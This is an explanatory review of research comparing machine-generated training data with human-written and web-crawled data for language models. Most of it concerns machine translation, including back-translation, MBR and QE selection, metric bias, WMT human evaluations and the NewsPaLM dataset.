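# Can machine-generated training data beat human-written and web-crawled data?

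## What is being compared, and what counts as a win?

A language model's training data is the text it learns from. Developers measure this data in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a new model learns to predict each token in a very large corpus from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples suited to some task, such as English sentences paired with their German translations.

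Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this text. GPT and BERT, two influential models from 2018 and 2019, were trained on books and Wikipedia (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*). Later corpora contained hundreds of gigabytes of web pages. FineWeb and DCLM, both from 2024, contain trillions of tokens and cover most of the web that a crawler can reach. That left little more web text to collect, so developers began to filter what they had for quality and to have models write more.

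Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote, wholly or in part. Natural data is text from the web or other sources that nobody generated deliberately for training. The model that writes synthetic data is the teacher, or generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studies the classic form, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A student that trains on synthetic text gets less information, because it receives only the tokens the teacher wrote.

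The practice began in machine translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English-German sentence pairs and far more German news text with no English counterpart. They had a model translate 3.6 million of the German sentences into English and added the new pairs to the training data of an English-to-German system. In this method, called back-translation, only the input is synthetic, so the system still learns to produce German from natural text. It raised the system's BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, by 2.8 to 3.4 points. When the team adapted the system to TED talks, human translations still worked better, with a score of 28.4 BLEU against 26.7 for back-translated talks. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, made the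 output synthetic instead. They trained a large teacher model on ordinary sentence pairs, had it translate the source sentences from those same pairs, and trained a smaller student model on its translations. With the fastest decoding method, the student scored 18.9 BLEU, against 14.7 for an identical model trained on the original translations.

### Three kinds of synthetic data

A teacher can write new outputs for existing inputs, such as a translation of a sentence from a news site or an answer to a question from an existing collection. The natural alternative is a human reference, the translation or answer a person wrote for the same input.

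Rewriting, or rephrasing, starts from a whole document. Niklaus and colleagues had models turn web pages into tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables, and mathematical word problems. The model supplies the form but takes most of the content from the page, so the obvious comparison is with training on the original page.

Text written from scratch has no such original, so researchers can compare it only with a corpus as a whole. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) gave a model keywords drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had it write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens each. The model has to supply the facts as well as the wording, and it can get the facts wrong. In these experiments, models trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on web text, while models trained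 only on textbooks did notably worse.

### Four comparisons

The cleanest test keeps the inputs fixed and changes only who wrote the outputs. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) took 30,426 English sentences from old test sets of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. They fine-tuned one copy of a translation model on human German translations of those sentences and other copies on translations written by a model, so any difference between the results comes from the German text. Later they used 200,000 English web sentences that had no human translations. The synthetic data then had more inputs as well as a different author, so its lead over the human translations reflects both differences.

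Comparisons of pretraining corpora usually use an equal number of tokens from each. Niklaus and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each and changed only the corpus. This measures how much each corpus helps the model per token, and the result depends heavily on which natural corpus is the baseline. Among their runs on web text alone, the average benchmark score ranged from 8.83 for the least educational pages of FineWeb to 13.77 for DCLM. That 4.94-point gap is wider than the 3.41 points by which their best synthetic mixture beat DCLM. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first language model, reports the same dependence. A model trained only on rephrased pages clearly outperformed one trained on low-quality originals but only matched models trained on better originals. Kang and colleagues use "web data" to mean unfiltered Common Crawl, a much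 weaker baseline than DCLM.

Other studies compare a small synthetic collection with a natural one many times its size. This is close to the choice a developer faces, since web data is plentiful and good synthetic data costs money to make. These results are also the hardest to interpret, because the two collections differ in author, size and usually cleanliness. A large web corpus may lose because it is full of mismatched sentence pairs, and a small natural set filtered with the same care might also have beaten it.

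Equal compute is the strictest accounting. If *k* students share one teacher, the cost of each student is

C = C(student training) + C(generation) + C(teacher training) / *k*.

Busbridge and colleagues studied the case where students copy the teacher's probabilities, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. If the budget must also cover training a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining is the better use of compute. Given enough data or compute, distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary pretraining.

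The compute needed to generate data also varies widely. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to produce 486 billion tokens with a small model. They estimate that REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model, took roughly 352,000 GPU-hours. Comparing datasets at equal token counts ignores this difference.

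Whether one of their datasets, the tutorials, beat web data depended on the baseline and on whether the tutorials were mixed with original pages. They made the tutorials from the more educational pages of FineWeb. A model trained only on tutorials averaged 12.32, compared with 11.82 for the original pages and 13.77 for DCLM. When original pages made up half of the training text, the average rose to 14.30 and passed DCLM. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens.

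In all of these comparisons, the teacher had itself learned largely from human text. Finkelstein and colleagues even fine-tuned their strongest teacher, Google's PaLM-2 Bison, on the same human translations that the synthetic data was compared with, so its students benefited indirectly from those translations. A win for synthetic data therefore shows which text to train the next model on, not that human text was unnecessary. It also leaves open what happens when the step is repeated many times, which may lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over successive models.

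### How researchers measure a win

Pretraining studies often report held-out loss. The researcher sets aside some text, lets the trained model predict it token by token, and averages the surprise:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e raised to the power L. Loss changes smoothly as models and corpora grow, which makes it convenient for scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict it from model size and amount of data.

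The set-aside text is normally natural, though, and a model can get worse at predicting natural text while getting better at its task. Kim and Rush's student model that gained 4.2 BLEU points also rose in perplexity from 8.2 to 22.7, so the synthetic data lost badly by that measure. The student put 16.9% of its probability on a single translation, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary model, which left less for the other wordings a human translator might choose. Kang and colleagues rely on loss throughout, but list this as a limitation and note that loss "is not our final goal".

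Benchmarks come closer to that goal. They are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and higher scores are better. An average over several benchmarks can hide losses on some of them. Niklaus and colleagues found that synthetic data in table form scored 18.72 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD, a reading test, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, from 9.25 to 7.66. A different selection of tests could have reversed the overall result. The researchers also caution that text in question-and-answer form may help partly because the tests take that form, which would not show that the text itself is better.

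Translation has its own measures. BLEU counts only the words that match a human reference translation, so it can give a low score to a good translation that is worded differently. Newer metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. COMET22, which Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) describe in *COMET-22*, scores a translation using the source sentence and a human reference, and higher is better. In the team's tests, COMET22 agreed with professional translators on which of two translation systems was better in 74% of cases on average, while BLEU agreed in 53%, barely better than chance. Google's MetricX metrics predict a penalty for errors, so lower is better. Even their developers, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), write in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that human evaluation is still the most reliable way to assess translation.

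MetricX imitates a human scoring method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out the now common version in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators see the whole document, highlight up to five errors in each segment, and label each error by type and severity. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A perfect segment scores 0, and one too garbled to analyse scores 25, the worst possible. A sentence with one serious mistranslation and two clumsy phrases would score 7.

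Whether machine text is judged to match human text depends a good deal on who rates it. In the Chinese-to-English part of WMT 2020, crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine. Professionals using MQM ranked the same translation second of ten, behind only the other human translation.

### Using the same metric to select and to judge

Many synthetic datasets are built by selection. In translation, a teacher model generates hundreds of candidates, and a metric is used to choose which one to keep. QE reranking uses the metric to score each candidate without a reference translation, while MBR decoding uses it to find the candidate most similar, on average, to the others. The same metric can't then fairly evaluate a student model trained on the selected translations. Every learned metric misses some errors and scores some stylistic habits too highly, so selecting the highest-scoring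 candidates keeps some bad translations along with the good ones. The student learns from both, and the metric misses the same errors again when it is used to score the student.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, using existing translations instead of synthetic ones. From a pool of 10 million sentence pairs, they chose one set of 80,000 at random and three more sets of the same size, each with a different metric. They then fine-tuned the same small model on each set. For English to Chinese, the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection scored 72.99 on COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET22 that needs no reference, while the model trained on MetricX's selection scored 72.08. The order reversed on the reference-free version of MetricX, where lower is better and the two models scored 2.59 and 2.44 respectively. Selected data beat random data on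 nearly all the metrics, so the gain from selection was probably real, but the scores could not show which selection was best.

Switching to another metric only partly helps, because most learned metrics share training data and design. When Pombal and colleagues used one metric, BLEURT, to choose among a model's translations, they also inflated scores on the closely related COMET. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a safer design, in which one metric picks the translations, five others evaluate them, and human raters check the English-Japanese results. Finkelstein and colleagues selected their data with BLEURT and a version of MetricX, and wrote that such metrics "cannot be trusted as unbiased measures of model quality". They relied instead on an older COMET model, although it had learned from the same human ratings as BLEURT. To check it,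 they hired nine professional translators to mark errors in the output of five of their English-German systems, and the resulting ranking matched COMET's.

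## Can a model's translations teach better than human references?

A translation model usually produces a sentence by beam search, which builds it token by token and keeps only the few most probable versions at each step. The result is often not the best translation the model could produce, because the model's probabilities only loosely match human preferences. MBR decoding and QE reranking sample many translations from the model and use a quality metric to choose one. This usually gives a better translation, but it takes far too much computation to do for every sentence a user types. Finkelstein and colleagues used these methods once, to make training data, and tested whether a student model trained on the chosen translations would keep the improved quality when using only beam search.

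### Choosing one translation out of many

Both methods start from a set H of n candidate translations. The teacher generates each candidate by sampling one token at a time, excluding tokens with a probability below 2%. Finkelstein and colleagues sampled 256 candidates per sentence.

MBR decoding has no human reference to compare the candidates with, so it uses the candidates themselves as substitutes. It takes a metric u(h, y), which normally scores a translation h against a reference y, and keeps the candidate with the highest average score against the whole set:

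h(MBR) = argmax over h in H of (1/n) Σ u(h, y), summed over all y in H.

Suppose there are three candidates. The metric gives 0.8 for candidates 1 and 2, 0.3 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 2 and 3, and 1 for any candidate compared with itself. The averages are:

- candidate 1: (1 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.70
- candidate 2: (0.8 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.77
- candidate 3: (0.3 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.60

MBR decoding keeps candidate 2, which is fairly close to both of the others. This tends to remove mistakes that appear in only a few of the samples, but not mistakes that most of them share. It can also reject a correct but unusual wording in favor of a common one.

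QE reranking ignores how the candidates relate to each other. Its metric compares each one with the source sentence s:

h(QE) = argmax over h in H of u(h, s).

In the example it could well pick candidate 3, if that were the only one to get a difficult word right.

MBR decoding takes far more compute than QE reranking. It scores every candidate against every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, and 256 candidates need about 65,000. QE reranking scores each candidate once. For 200,000 sentences, MBR scoring took 5.1 hours on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, while QE scoring took 7.3 hours on 32 chips of an older generation. The QE data may not have needed 256 candidates, since students trained on the best of 32 did just as well.

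### The English-German and English-Japanese results

The English-German student had 375 million parameters and had already trained on about 89 million sentences. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it on human or machine translations of the 30,426 old WMT test sentences, or on machine translations of the 200,000 web sentences, which came from Common Crawl. The teacher was either the student itself or PaLM-2 Bison, a much larger language model. MBR decoding used BLEURT as its metric, and QE reranking used a reference-free version of MetricX. The scores below are COMET20 scores on the WMT 2022 test set. COMET20 is the older COMET model, and higher scores are better.

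| Fine-tuning data | Source sentences | COMET20 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 57.79 |
| Student's own beam-search output | 30,426 | 57.08 |
| Student's own output, MBR | 30,426 | 58.02 |
| Student's own output, QE | 30,426 | 59.63 |
| Human references | 30,426 | 60.95 |
| Student's own output, MBR | 200,000 | 59.94 |
| Student's own output, QE | 200,000 | 60.49 |
| PaLM-2 output, QE | 200,000 | 62.34 |
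| PaLM-2 output, MBR | 200,000 | 63.51 |

Students trained on the two PaLM-2 datasets scored 1.39 and 2.56 points higher than the student trained on human references. The better of the two also narrowly beat the winner of that year's WMT competition, which scored 63.26. The MBR result could partly reflect a bias that BLEURT and COMET20 share. But the PaLM-2 MBR student also did slightly better on a version of MetricX, a metric from a different family, with a predicted error of 0.64 against 0.68 for the student trained on references.

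Training on the references before PaLM-2's translations made almost no difference. The MBR student's score rose from 63.51 to 63.62, and the QE student's from 62.34 to 62.35. Training on the references first did help when the student then trained on its own translations. The QE student scored 61.11 with this training and 60.49 without it.

For English-Japanese, only 1,000 sentences had human references. Fine-tuning on those raised the base model's score from 47.04 to 50.96. The student's own QE-selected translations of 200,000 web sentences raised it to 53.73, and PaLM-2's raised it to 60.63, almost ten points more than the human references did. However, this compares 200,000 examples with 1,000.

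For English-German, professional translators' MQM scores, where lower is better, ranked the models in the same order as COMET20. The base model scored 1.422 with beam search and 1.289 with QE reranking, while the student trained on human references scored 1.183. Further training on its own QE-selected translations lowered this to 1.099, or to 1.085 with PaLM-2's instead. The 0.084 improvement from its own translations equals about one fewer minor error in every twelve segments. These ratings show that selected machine translations improved a student that had already learned from human ones. The translators didn't rate any students that had skipped the human references, so only automatic metrics support the claim that machine translations can replace those references.

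### How much of the lead comes from the translations?

With the same source sentences, training the student on English-German human references gave scores 2.93 points higher than training it on its own MBR-selected translations, and 1.32 points higher than training it on its own QE-selected ones. Most of the gap to the QE student came from conversations, where the student trained on references led by 3.35 points. The two scored almost the same on social media posts. Finkelstein and colleagues also trained students on smaller samples of the references and found that 5,000 human translations worked about as well as 30,000 QE-selected ones.

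Results differed for other language pairs. For German-English, with 30,695 shared source sentences, the QE student scored 55.10 and the student trained on references scored 54.15. For English-Japanese, the scores were 51.39 and 50.96. The Japanese result is fragile because the newer COMET22 metric reversed it, with 86.67 for the QE student and 86.81 for the reference student. The German-English lead held on both metrics. So a model trained on its own translations can sometimes beat one trained on human translations of the same sentences, but only by a small margin, and the two large datasets, of about 30,000 sentences each, gave opposite results.

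PaLM-2's students had more than six times as many source sentences as the student trained on references. Moving from the old test sentences to the 200,000 web sentences raised the self-taught students' scores by 1.92 points with MBR decoding and 0.86 with QE reranking. If PaLM-2's students gained as much, only a quarter to two fifths of their lead over the student trained on references would be left. The experiments did not include a run with PaLM-2 translations of the original 30,426 sentences, which would have settled how much of the lead came from the extra sentences. In practice the extra sentences are a fair advantage, since English text is more plentiful than professional translations of it. But the results do not show that a single PaLM-2 translation is a better example than a single human one, and PaLM-2 had itself been trained on the same references.

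Selection and the stronger teacher contributed about equally. The student trained on references scored 60.95. Training it further on unselected PaLM-2 output raised its score to 61.61, while MBR-selected output raised it to 63.62. When the student was its own teacher, its beam-search translations of the web sentences lowered its score to 60.06, just as beam-search output had lowered the base model's, while its MBR-selected translations raised it to 61.49. Selection added 2.01 points with PaLM-2 as the teacher and 1.43 with the student as its own teacher. Switching to PaLM-2 added 1.55 points without selection and 2.13 with it. The metric used for selection learned from human ratings, and it adds information that the student's own most probable output lacks.

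QE reranking worked better when the small student learned from its own translations, while MBR decoding worked better when PaLM-2 was the teacher. The researchers suggest that the small model's samples were too poor to serve as references for MBR decoding, while PaLM-2's were good enough. A second round of QE fine-tuning, on translations from the first round's student, lowered the score from 59.63 to 58.06. The same group later applied the selection methods on a larger scale to create the NewsPaLM dataset.

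### How good are the human references?

A student model that trains on references learns to imitate them, including their mistakes. If the references are worse than a good model's translations, the translations should teach better.

The best evidence on this comes from WMT's yearly human evaluations. In 2025 the organisers hired agencies to translate the test documents, and annotators rated those translations alongside the competing systems' output. For most languages, the annotators marked the errors in each text and then scored it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs with a human translation. The ratings could not reliably separate the members of that group. In English-Russian the human translation scored 70.5, against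 83.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in English-Chinese ten systems ranked above it. But in English-Icelandic it scored 87.5, against 77.6 for the best system, and it also held first place alone in Estonian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic.

Human translators can do better than these references. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the references do not go through the checks that a published book or a sworn translation does, and different agencies produced them for different languages. The ratings have problems too. A researcher with translation experience rechecked part of the English-Serbian data and found obviously wrong words that the annotators had left unmarked and correct passages that they had marked as errors. In a new round of annotation on 40 documents, Gemini still clearly beat the human translation, though the human translator had more exceptionally idiomatic passages. *Refined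 Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a 2026 study of WMT 2024 translations, has similarly mixed results. It ranks machine systems ahead of the human reference on accuracy, but the overall ranking changes with the rating method.

In 2026 the human translators did better. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses that year's WMT ratings for 44 systems across 16 language pairs. Translations people wrote from scratch came first. Machine translations that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on whether scores were averaged over documents or segments. The exact rankings mean little, because the human entries covered only six of the 16 pairs and annotators did not rate every system on the same texts. Still, the result rules out the simple account that machines overtook human translators in 2025 and stayed ahead.

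An automatic metric ranked the same kinds of entry very differently. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the corrected machine translations had an average rank of 1.3, and the human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. If metrics can undervalue human translations from scratch this badly, a low metric score alone is weak evidence that a reference is poor.

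That matters for the most direct study of references as training data, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues' *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). They had trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model, ALMA, on FLORES-200, a respected collection of professional translations. They compared those references with translations by ALMA and GPT-4 in five languages paired with English, using two large metrics that need no reference. For translation into English, the references averaged 85.31 on the first metric and GPT-4 averaged 89.21. GPT-4's version scored higher for 79% of sentences. For translation from English, the references scored slightly higher, at 87.85 to 87.30.

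The into-English figures are weaker evidence against human references than they look. FLORES-200 was built by having translators put English sentences into the other languages, so the English "references" are the original text, and the models were translating from human translations. In the paper's own example, the English sentence reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where CEP is Haiti's electoral council. The Chinese version says that Martelly was chosen for the council for the fifth time. GPT-4 and ALMA translated the Chinese faithfully, and Xu and colleagues count the English as the flawed version because it leaves out the council's full name. But Martelly was Haiti's president, and the original most likely means the fifth council formed under him. If so, the Chinese is the bad translation. For translation out of English, where the references are human translations, the two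 metrics rated GPT-4's version higher for 49% and 38% of sentences. Given those numbers, replacing every reference would be a mistake, though replacing some of them might help.

Xu and colleagues tried something close to that. For each sentence they took the human text, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation, and labelled the one with the highest metric score as preferred. The human text won only 17% of the time for German and 27% for Czech, with the other languages in between. Fine-tuning ALMA on the preferred versions helped a little for translation into English and slightly lowered the scores for translation out of it. The gains came from also showing the model the worst of the three. Contrastive preference optimization minimises, on average over the data,

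L = −log σ(β log π(y₊|x) − β log π(y₋|x)) − log π(y₊|x),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a translation of the source x, y₊ is the preferred translation, y₋ is the lowest-scoring one, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the gap counts. The first term pushes the two probabilities apart, and the second is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred version. On the first metric, the average score out of English rose from 82.66 to 85.74, while plain fine-tuning left it at 82.42. Since the same metrics had chosen the data, the researchers also asked four bilingual speakers to rate 400 Chinese-English translations from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. Better examples alone did little for a model that was already good. It also needed to learn what to avoid.

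### Can metrics still find the best translation?

All of these methods depend on a metric that can tell a good translation from a slightly better one. A warning sign came in the 2023 experiments, when Finkelstein and colleagues applied QE reranking to PaLM-2's English-German output. The MetricX score rose, as it had to, but COMET20 fell from 63.23 to 60.86. At WMT 2025, a system trained against automatic metrics came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, then fell well below the best systems when people rated the translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding.

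Kanojia and colleagues ran into a cruder failure when they tried to build machine-made references for evaluating other systems. They collected up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents and combined QE metrics to pick the best. About 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language, including 51 of the 198 meant to be in Kazakh, which were in fluent Russian. A language check removed these, but the choice among the remaining candidates was still poor. Human raters scored the selected translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini within about two points of the strongest WMT systems, while those from a smaller open translation model were 14 to 17 points behind on the same passages.

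Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, drew eight WMT 2025 translations of each of about 200 texts for English-Chinese and about 200 for English-Russian, then checked how often a method picked the translation that human raters had scored highest. Random guessing would pick it 12.5% of the time, and the six quality estimation (QE) metrics picked it between 11% and 18% of the time.

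Large language models did better as judges when they compared two translations at a time. Wu and colleagues had the judge compare every pair twice, reversing the order the second time because judges often favour the translation in a particular position, and kept the translation with the most wins. The best judges found the top translation 22% of the time for Chinese and 37% for Russian. As in MBR decoding, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, and each comparison is a call to a large model. The test was harder than the one in 2023, which used 256 random samples from one small model. Those samples probably included many bad translations that even a mediocre metric could reject, while the eight candidates here came from competing systems, many of them strong.

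## Can a million machine translations beat 300 million pairs from the web?

The student models in the 2023 experiments could already translate before they were trained on the selected machine translations. Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024), in *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, tested whether such translations could train a model from scratch. They had PaLM-2 Bison translate news text between English and German and trained new models on the result. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on the WMT 2023 training data, which contains 296 million sentence pairs, mostly from the web.

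### How the team built the dataset

The source text came from Newscrawl, a public collection of online news with 398 million lines of English and 507 million of German. The team used it both as single sentences, which averaged 37.5 tokens in English, and as passages of up to 512 tokens, made by joining consecutive sentences from the same article.

Translating all of this would have cost far too much, and a random sample would have contained mostly the most common kinds of news. So the team used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar lists. An algorithm then merged neighbouring texts into 3,287 clusters of English sentences and 3,826 clusters of English passages. The team drew equally from every cluster to get about a million English sentences and 926,000 English passages, and similar amounts of German text.

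PaLM-2 had five example translations in its prompt but, unlike in 2023, no fine-tuning on translation. It generated 512 candidates for each source text. For sentences, the team chose among them by MBR decoding with BLEURT, which takes about 262,000 comparisons per sentence. The passages were too long for BLEURT, and MBR decoding with MetricX would have taken too much compute, so the team used QE reranking with MetricX for those. They also made a version of the dataset by greedy decoding, in which the model generates one translation by taking the most probable token at every step.

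The students had 602 million parameters. As in 2023, the team judged the results mainly by COMET. The table gives COMET22 scores, where higher is better.

| Training data | Examples (English-German) | English-German, WMT 2023 test | English-German, WMT 2024 test | German-English, WMT 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All WMT 2023 training data | 296 million | 78.79 | 77.79 | 82.41 |
| Its best million pairs by quality filter | 1 million | 43.18 | 49.38 | 57.27 |
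| Synthetic sentences, MBR | 1 million | 72.05 | 69.88 | 80.55 |
| Synthetic passages, QE | 0.93 million | 80.62 | 76.72 | 82.33 |
| Both, mixed 9:1 | 1.9 million | 79.68 | 75.93 | 82.02 |
| Greedy sentences and passages, mixed 9:1 | 1.9 million | 81.67 | 77.81 | 83.30 |

On the 2023 English-German test, the QE passages beat a web corpus with 300 times as many examples by 1.83 points. The difference in size is smaller when measured in tokens, because the English passages average 364.5 tokens each. If a typical web sentence has 20, the web corpus contains about 18 times as much text.

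The filtered web data did extremely badly. Even a random quarter of the MBR sentences, about 250,000 pairs, trained a better English-German model, which scored 59.75. But the filter kept only 0.3% of the web pairs, a much smaller share than usual, and the team notes that the result does not contradict earlier gains from milder filtering. Choosing only the highest-scoring pairs may also have left little variety. *CAT-Translate* (Jinnai, 2026) reports this problem with Japanese-English web data, where a quality filter removed bad translations but also good ones of slang and other non-standard text. Jinnai trained on translations by OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead. Finkelstein and colleagues did not try a random million web pairs, or a million drawn evenly from clusters, so their comparison doesn't show how well the best possible million would do.

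### How much depends on the test?

Both English-German test sets consist of paragraphs. The web corpus is mostly single sentences, and only about 3 million of its 296 million pairs came with the document boundaries needed to build passages. The synthetic passages therefore resembled the test much more closely. A student trained only on synthetic single sentences scored 6.74 points worse than one trained on the web corpus, and its quality fell as the source texts got longer. The quality of the student trained on synthetic passages stayed steady.

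The German-English results also suggest that length mattered. The German sentences in the dataset averaged 77.3 tokens, about twice as many as the English ones, and the student trained on sentences alone trailed the web model by only 1.86 points. The team would have needed a large web corpus of passages to separate the effect of length from that of authorship.

For German-English, the QE passages clearly beat the web data on MetricX, with a predicted error of 4.01 against 5.55, but scored slightly lower on COMET22, with 82.33 against 82.41. The near tie on COMET22 is more trustworthy, because MetricX was also used to select the passages. The greedy data beat the web data on both metrics.

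The English-German win also disappeared on the 2024 test, whose results are in the paper's appendix. There the QE passages lost to the web by 1.07 points and the greedy data tied with it. The scores by type of text show why:

| WMT 2024 test texts | Web data | QE passages |
|---|---|---|
| News | 81.20 | 84.01 |
| Speech | 80.04 | 81.38 |
| Social media | 76.44 | 75.95 |
| Literary | 75.95 | 68.01 |

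Newscrawl contains only news, and the student trained on it translated fiction badly. The 2023 test contained news, social media posts, speech and user reviews, but no literary texts. The synthetic passages gave better results on every type of text in the test except speech.

Using both kinds of data removed the weakness. Fine-tuning the model trained on web data on the MBR sentences raised its literary score from 75.95 to 78.56 and its overall score on the 2024 test from 77.79 to 80.96.

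### Why did plain greedy output work better from scratch?

The greedy and selected datasets translate the same source texts. When the team trained new English-German models on the same 9:1 mixture of sentences and passages, the greedy version scored 81.67 on the 2023 test and the selected version scored 79.68. Selection did better in the earlier 2023 result, but those students were being fine-tuned. It also did better here when the team fine-tuned the web-trained model, scoring 82.52 against 81.49 for the greedy mixture.

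After reading examples, the researchers suggested that greedy translations are easier to learn because they follow the source closely. In one example, an English sentence begins "While President Trump has not commented on Lewis' death". The greedy German translation keeps this structure, while the MBR translation breaks the sentence in two. Such a free translation may make it harder for a model with no prior training in German to learn which words correspond.

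The MBR translation in that example also has an ungrammatical German compound for "White House press secretary", which the greedy version gets right. Errors that BLEURT missed could therefore partly explain why the selected data did worse, but they are unlikely to be the whole reason, because the same data worked better for fine-tuning.

To test their explanation, the researchers trained models on both datasets in different orders. Models trained on greedy data and then selected data scored 82.78 for English-German and 84.05 for German-English. Models trained in the reverse order scored 81.48 and 83.08. The researchers expected this result if a model should learn the easier translations first, but it would also occur if the last dataset simply had the most influence on a model's style, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The reverse order also scored slightly lower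 than greedy data alone, so starting with the selected translations brought no benefit.

A large web corpus was the better starting point on two of the three tests. The model that trained on greedy and then selected data, without the web corpus, scored 79.37 on the 2024 texts and 84.05 on German-English. The model that started with web data and then trained on the selected mixture scored 80.81 and 84.53. On the 2023 English-German test, the model without web data was narrowly ahead, by 82.78 to 82.52.

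### How many synthetic examples does a model need?

The team also trained models on a random quarter of the MBR sentences. These COMET22 scores are for the 2023 tests:

| Use of the MBR sentences | All | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|
| English-German, from scratch | 72.05 | 59.75 |
| English-German, fine-tuning | 82.69 | 82.11 |
| German-English, from scratch | 80.55 | 75.91 |
| German-English, fine-tuning | 84.57 | 84.33 |

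A new model has to learn the words and grammar of both languages from its training data, and 250,000 sentences are too few for that. A model that can already translate needs far fewer examples to improve. The researchers expect that a larger dataset would have further raised the scores of models trained from scratch but done little for fine-tuned ones.

Drawing evenly from the clusters mattered much less than the number of examples. The team compared the random quarter with another that imitated the original, uneven mix of news. Sampling evenly raised the English-German score by 0.66 points when training from scratch and by 0.23 in fine-tuning. For German-English, it lowered the from-scratch score by 0.64 and raised the fine-tuning score by 0.41. The test probably understates the benefit, because both quarters came from the finished dataset, whose clusters were already balanced, and the team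 could not fully recreate the original mix.

### What happened when other teams tried it?

Synthetic data did worse than web data in a direct comparison of models trained from scratch. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate the English records of the European Parliament into seven languages, producing 2 to 2.3 million sentence pairs per language. For three of the languages, the paper compared small models trained on these translations with models trained on HPLT, a corpus of web translations. It tested the models on FLORES-200 and scored them with ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one.

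| Language (from English) | Web pairs | ChrF, synthetic | ChrF, web | ChrF, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1.5 million | 53.00 | 54.63 | 56.20 |
| Icelandic | 2.7 million | 49.91 | 50.60 | 53.39 |
| Macedonian | 4.0 million | 57.72 | 62.09 | 62.92 |

The web data beat the synthetic data in all three languages, even in Basque, where the web corpus was smaller. The synthetic data had two disadvantages that NewsPaLM's did not. All of it came from parliamentary debates, and GPT-4o wrote only one translation of each text, so there was no way to pick the best of several. About 9,000 of the Georgian outputs were messages about the date of GPT-4o's training data instead of translations. The researchers also note that many web corpora already contain machine translations, so web data isn't necessarily human-written. Training on both corpora gave the best result every time, partly because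 the combined corpus was larger.

In *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tested how translation quality alone affects training. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on English-Xhosa pairs, then repeated the training with the same English sentences, replacing a Xhosa sentence whenever the teacher model, Llama 4 Scout, had written a version that scored higher on a quality-estimation metric. The student's BLEU score rose from 14 to 18, and its predicted error on MetricX, which was not used to select the translations, fell from 8 to 5.6. This shows that better translations train a better student, but it leaves open whether machine translations are better than human ones, because a model had also written the original Xhosa sentences. The method also needs a teacher that can write the language. When Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation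 Still Matters*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own translations into Odia, 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script.

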